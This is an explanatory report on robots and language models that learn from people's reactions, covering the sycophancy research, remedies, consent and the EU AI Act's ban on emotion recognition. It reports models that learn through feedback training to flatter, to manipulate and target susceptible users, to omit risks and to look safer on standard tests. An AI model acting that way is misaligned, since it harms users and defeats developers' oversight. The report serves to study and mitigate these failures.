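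Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. A robot that remembers Mara's family, moods and past reactions would have plenty of information it could use to target her.

The experiments show that a simple training method can teach harmful behaviour to a model that developers had trained to be safe, when that behaviour earns good ratings. Problematic behaviour also increased in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments do not show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to earn good ratings, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic.

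### What flattery does to people

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how sycophantic replies affect people dealing with an interpersonal conflict. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on the rating scales, for an AI with a plain style and one with a more human-like style.

| Rating | Plain style | Human-like style |
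|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of repairing the relationship | −1.43 | −1.52 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.12 | +2.00 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| Quality of the response | +0.62 | +0.23 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.55 | +0.01 |

With the plain style, people gave the sycophantic AI better ratings but became less willing to make up with the other person. If Mara complained to the robot about Joel and it took her side, she might like the robot more but get on worse with Joel, which is the opposite of the robot's purpose.

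The human-like style made sycophancy less rewarding for the AI but no less harmful. This may matter for robots, which often have a face and a voice, but the evidence for this effect of style is much weaker than the evidence for the main effects. All of these results are also based on what people said they intended to do. A person who says they are unlikely to apologise may still do so the next day, and intending to use an AI again is much weaker than depending on it.

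### From text to faces and voices

All of this evidence concerns language models and text, so it is an inference that a robot rewarded for smiles or a warm tone of voice would also learn to flatter or manipulate people.

The closest evidence from robots shows only that it can be easy to get more reactions from people, as Tran and colleagues' robot did by saying "oh wow" while people were talking. The researchers programmed that behaviour, so the robot did not discover it through training.

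Most of the robots that have learned from people's reactions could not have become very manipulative. Weber and colleagues' joke-telling robot could only choose between types of jokes and grimaces, so it could not learn to lie about somebody's work. A robot also gets few reactions from each person, so it learns both good and bad habits slowly. Neither limit would protect people from a robot that speaks through a language model and learns from thousands of users at once.

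Learning from facial expressions might even make the problem worse. Joel may smile at a compliment before he recognizes it as flattery and decides not to press thumbs-up.

### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to reward several things, as Sotopia-RL does with goals, relationships and knowledge. This works only if at least one of the extra measures falls when the agent flatters someone. In the sycophancy experiment with the plain style, perceived quality, moral trust and willingness to return all rose, so adding them to a reward for smiles would have given flattery more weight. Willingness to repair the relationship fell, so it would be a much better addition. OpenAI also trained its model on several reward signals, and the balance between them still went wrong.

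Developers can also penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, as Lee and colleagues did when they trained Llama 2 on conversation ratings. If the original model gives reply $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$ and the reward is $r(a)$, the best policy under a standard penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the tutor originally praised 10% of wrong answers and corrected the rest, and that praise earns +1 while correction earns −1. With $\beta = 2$, it will praise 23% of wrong answers, with $\beta = 1$ it will praise 45%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it will praise 86%. The penalty limits the damage, but at every strength the tutor praises more mistakes than before. A strong penalty also limits useful changes. A limit on average departure would do little against targeting, because a model that changes its behaviour with only 2% of users has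 one-fiftieth the average departure of a model that makes the same change with everyone.

In a statement reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Waiting for later outcomes can address short-term flattery only if those outcomes are something other than more reactions. In one setting tested by Williams and colleagues, simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model received credit for those ratings, so it learned to omit the risks. Return visits have a similar weakness, since sycophancy made people more willing to come back. The tutor's test is a better outcome because it measures what the learner can do.

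For rapport, a comparable outcome might be whether Mara and Joel ask each other for help a month later, but credit assignment would be even harder than with a session rating.

Measures that developers keep out of training can detect problems that the reward misses, if they cover the right behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their harmful models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores from the original model disappeared. A small sample can also miss targeted behaviour. If 2% of conversations contain manipulation, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 33% chance of seeing one, compared with 87% for a reviewer who reads 100. It would help to sample more heavily from people who seem lonely or dependent on the agent, and to look at the worst results as well as the average.

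Even a good check becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions of a robot. If they train fifty versions and release the one with the best private ratings from users, they are optimising those ratings too.

Williams and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was to add examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped making false claims about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter detected less reliably.

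Finally, the robot could show people how it interprets them and let them correct it. If a screen displayed "Joel disliked that question", Joel could reply that he had been squinting at the sun. This is a good remedy for misreadings and would give people some control over the robot's record of them. It would do much less to prevent flattery, because a flattered person would confirm the robot's reading. Joel might also be unwilling to correct the robot in front of Mara if it wrongly showed that he liked her favourite topic.

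The tutor's test and the willingness to repair a relationship are the most promising of these measures because pleasing the person does not automatically improve either measure. The other remedies are worth using, but mainly to limit or detect the damage.

### Consent, bystanders and faked reactions

A person who grimaces at a robot may not know that the grimace will change how the robot treats the next person. The European Commission warns that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition without knowing it.

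Telling people that a robot learns from their reactions makes those reactions partly deliberate, as it did with Li and colleagues' museum visitors. This is a poor reason for a designer to keep quiet, because the visitors' faces became easier to interpret, and a robot that depends on people not knowing this would stop working properly as soon as they found out.

Bystanders are harder to protect. If a colleague at the next table laughs, the robot's microphones pick it up, even though she never agreed to take part. To leave her out reliably, the robot would have to recognise who has consented, which could mean storing a face or voice profile. Simpler options are to point the camera only at two chairs, discard speech from other directions, and start recording only when both people at the table have switched the robot on. Consent is also difficult to withdraw. The company can delete Mara's videos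 when she asks, but a reward model trained on them will still reflect them unless somebody retrains it without them.

People who know how the robot learns can also fake their reactions. Suppose Mara and Joel each laugh after 60% of questions about books and 50% of questions about football, and the robot's reward is the average of their two rates. Joel prefers football, so he stops himself from laughing whenever books come up. The average for books falls to 30%, and the robot switches to football even though Mara still laughs more often at questions about books. Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering as one reason ratings can mislead, and suggest that users could train a model with memory to behave harmfully only with them.

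Joel's straight face may be the only control he has. A button for changing the subject would let him openly say what he wants, and Mara could then object.

### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

In the European Union, the robot at Mara and Joel's table would probably be illegal. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voices, gestures and even typing rhythm. They give these examples:

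| System | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Infers the emotional tone of a work team from voices and video | Yes |
| Detects anger in a call centre's employees | Yes |
| Detects anger in a call centre's customers | No |
| Infers students' interest and attention for a school | Yes |
| Language-learning app with emotion recognition, used outside any school | No |
| The same app, when a school requires it | Yes |
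| Care robot used in medicine | No |
| Infers emotion from written text alone | No |

The first example closely resembles Mara and Joel's robot. The Commission notes that such systems typically aim to foster social awareness and prevent conflict, but still considers them prohibited. The ban has no exception for employees who consent, because it is meant to address the power imbalance between them and their employer.

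The legal question depends partly on whether a system describes a signal or interprets it. According to the European Commission, observing that somebody is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. A reaction mapping that estimates how satisfied or amused Joel is probably counts as emotion recognition, even if it only turns facial movements into a number and never names an emotion. The Act lists satisfaction and amusement among the emotions it covers, and the Commission wants the term read broadly. Courts could still disagree with the Commission's reading.

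The medical exception covers only certified medical devices and help for people with particular needs, such as employees with autism. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer may not use it to monitor general stress, burnout or job satisfaction. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results have no effect on the working relationship and never reach the people who make personnel decisions.

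The ban would probably also cover a school robot that, like Tega, was rewarded when children's faces were expressive. A shop robot may infer customers' emotions, provided it does not also track the staff. The Act classes such systems as high-risk and sets further requirements for them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed in July, postponed the main requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged.

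According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a duty to inform people took effect on 2 August 2026. The operator must tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children, no later than their first exposure, even if the software analyses the recordings afterwards (European Commission, 2026). The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is there, although data protection law may. A notice does not make a prohibited system lawful, so a sign beside Mara and Joel's table would not be enough.

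The robot could still ask people for ratings, let them choose topics with a button, and measure how evenly they share the conversation. It might also learn from what they say, although the Commission's example concerns written text and it is less clear how the ban treats transcribed speech. An office robot for the EU would therefore have to rely mostly on feedback people give on purpose.
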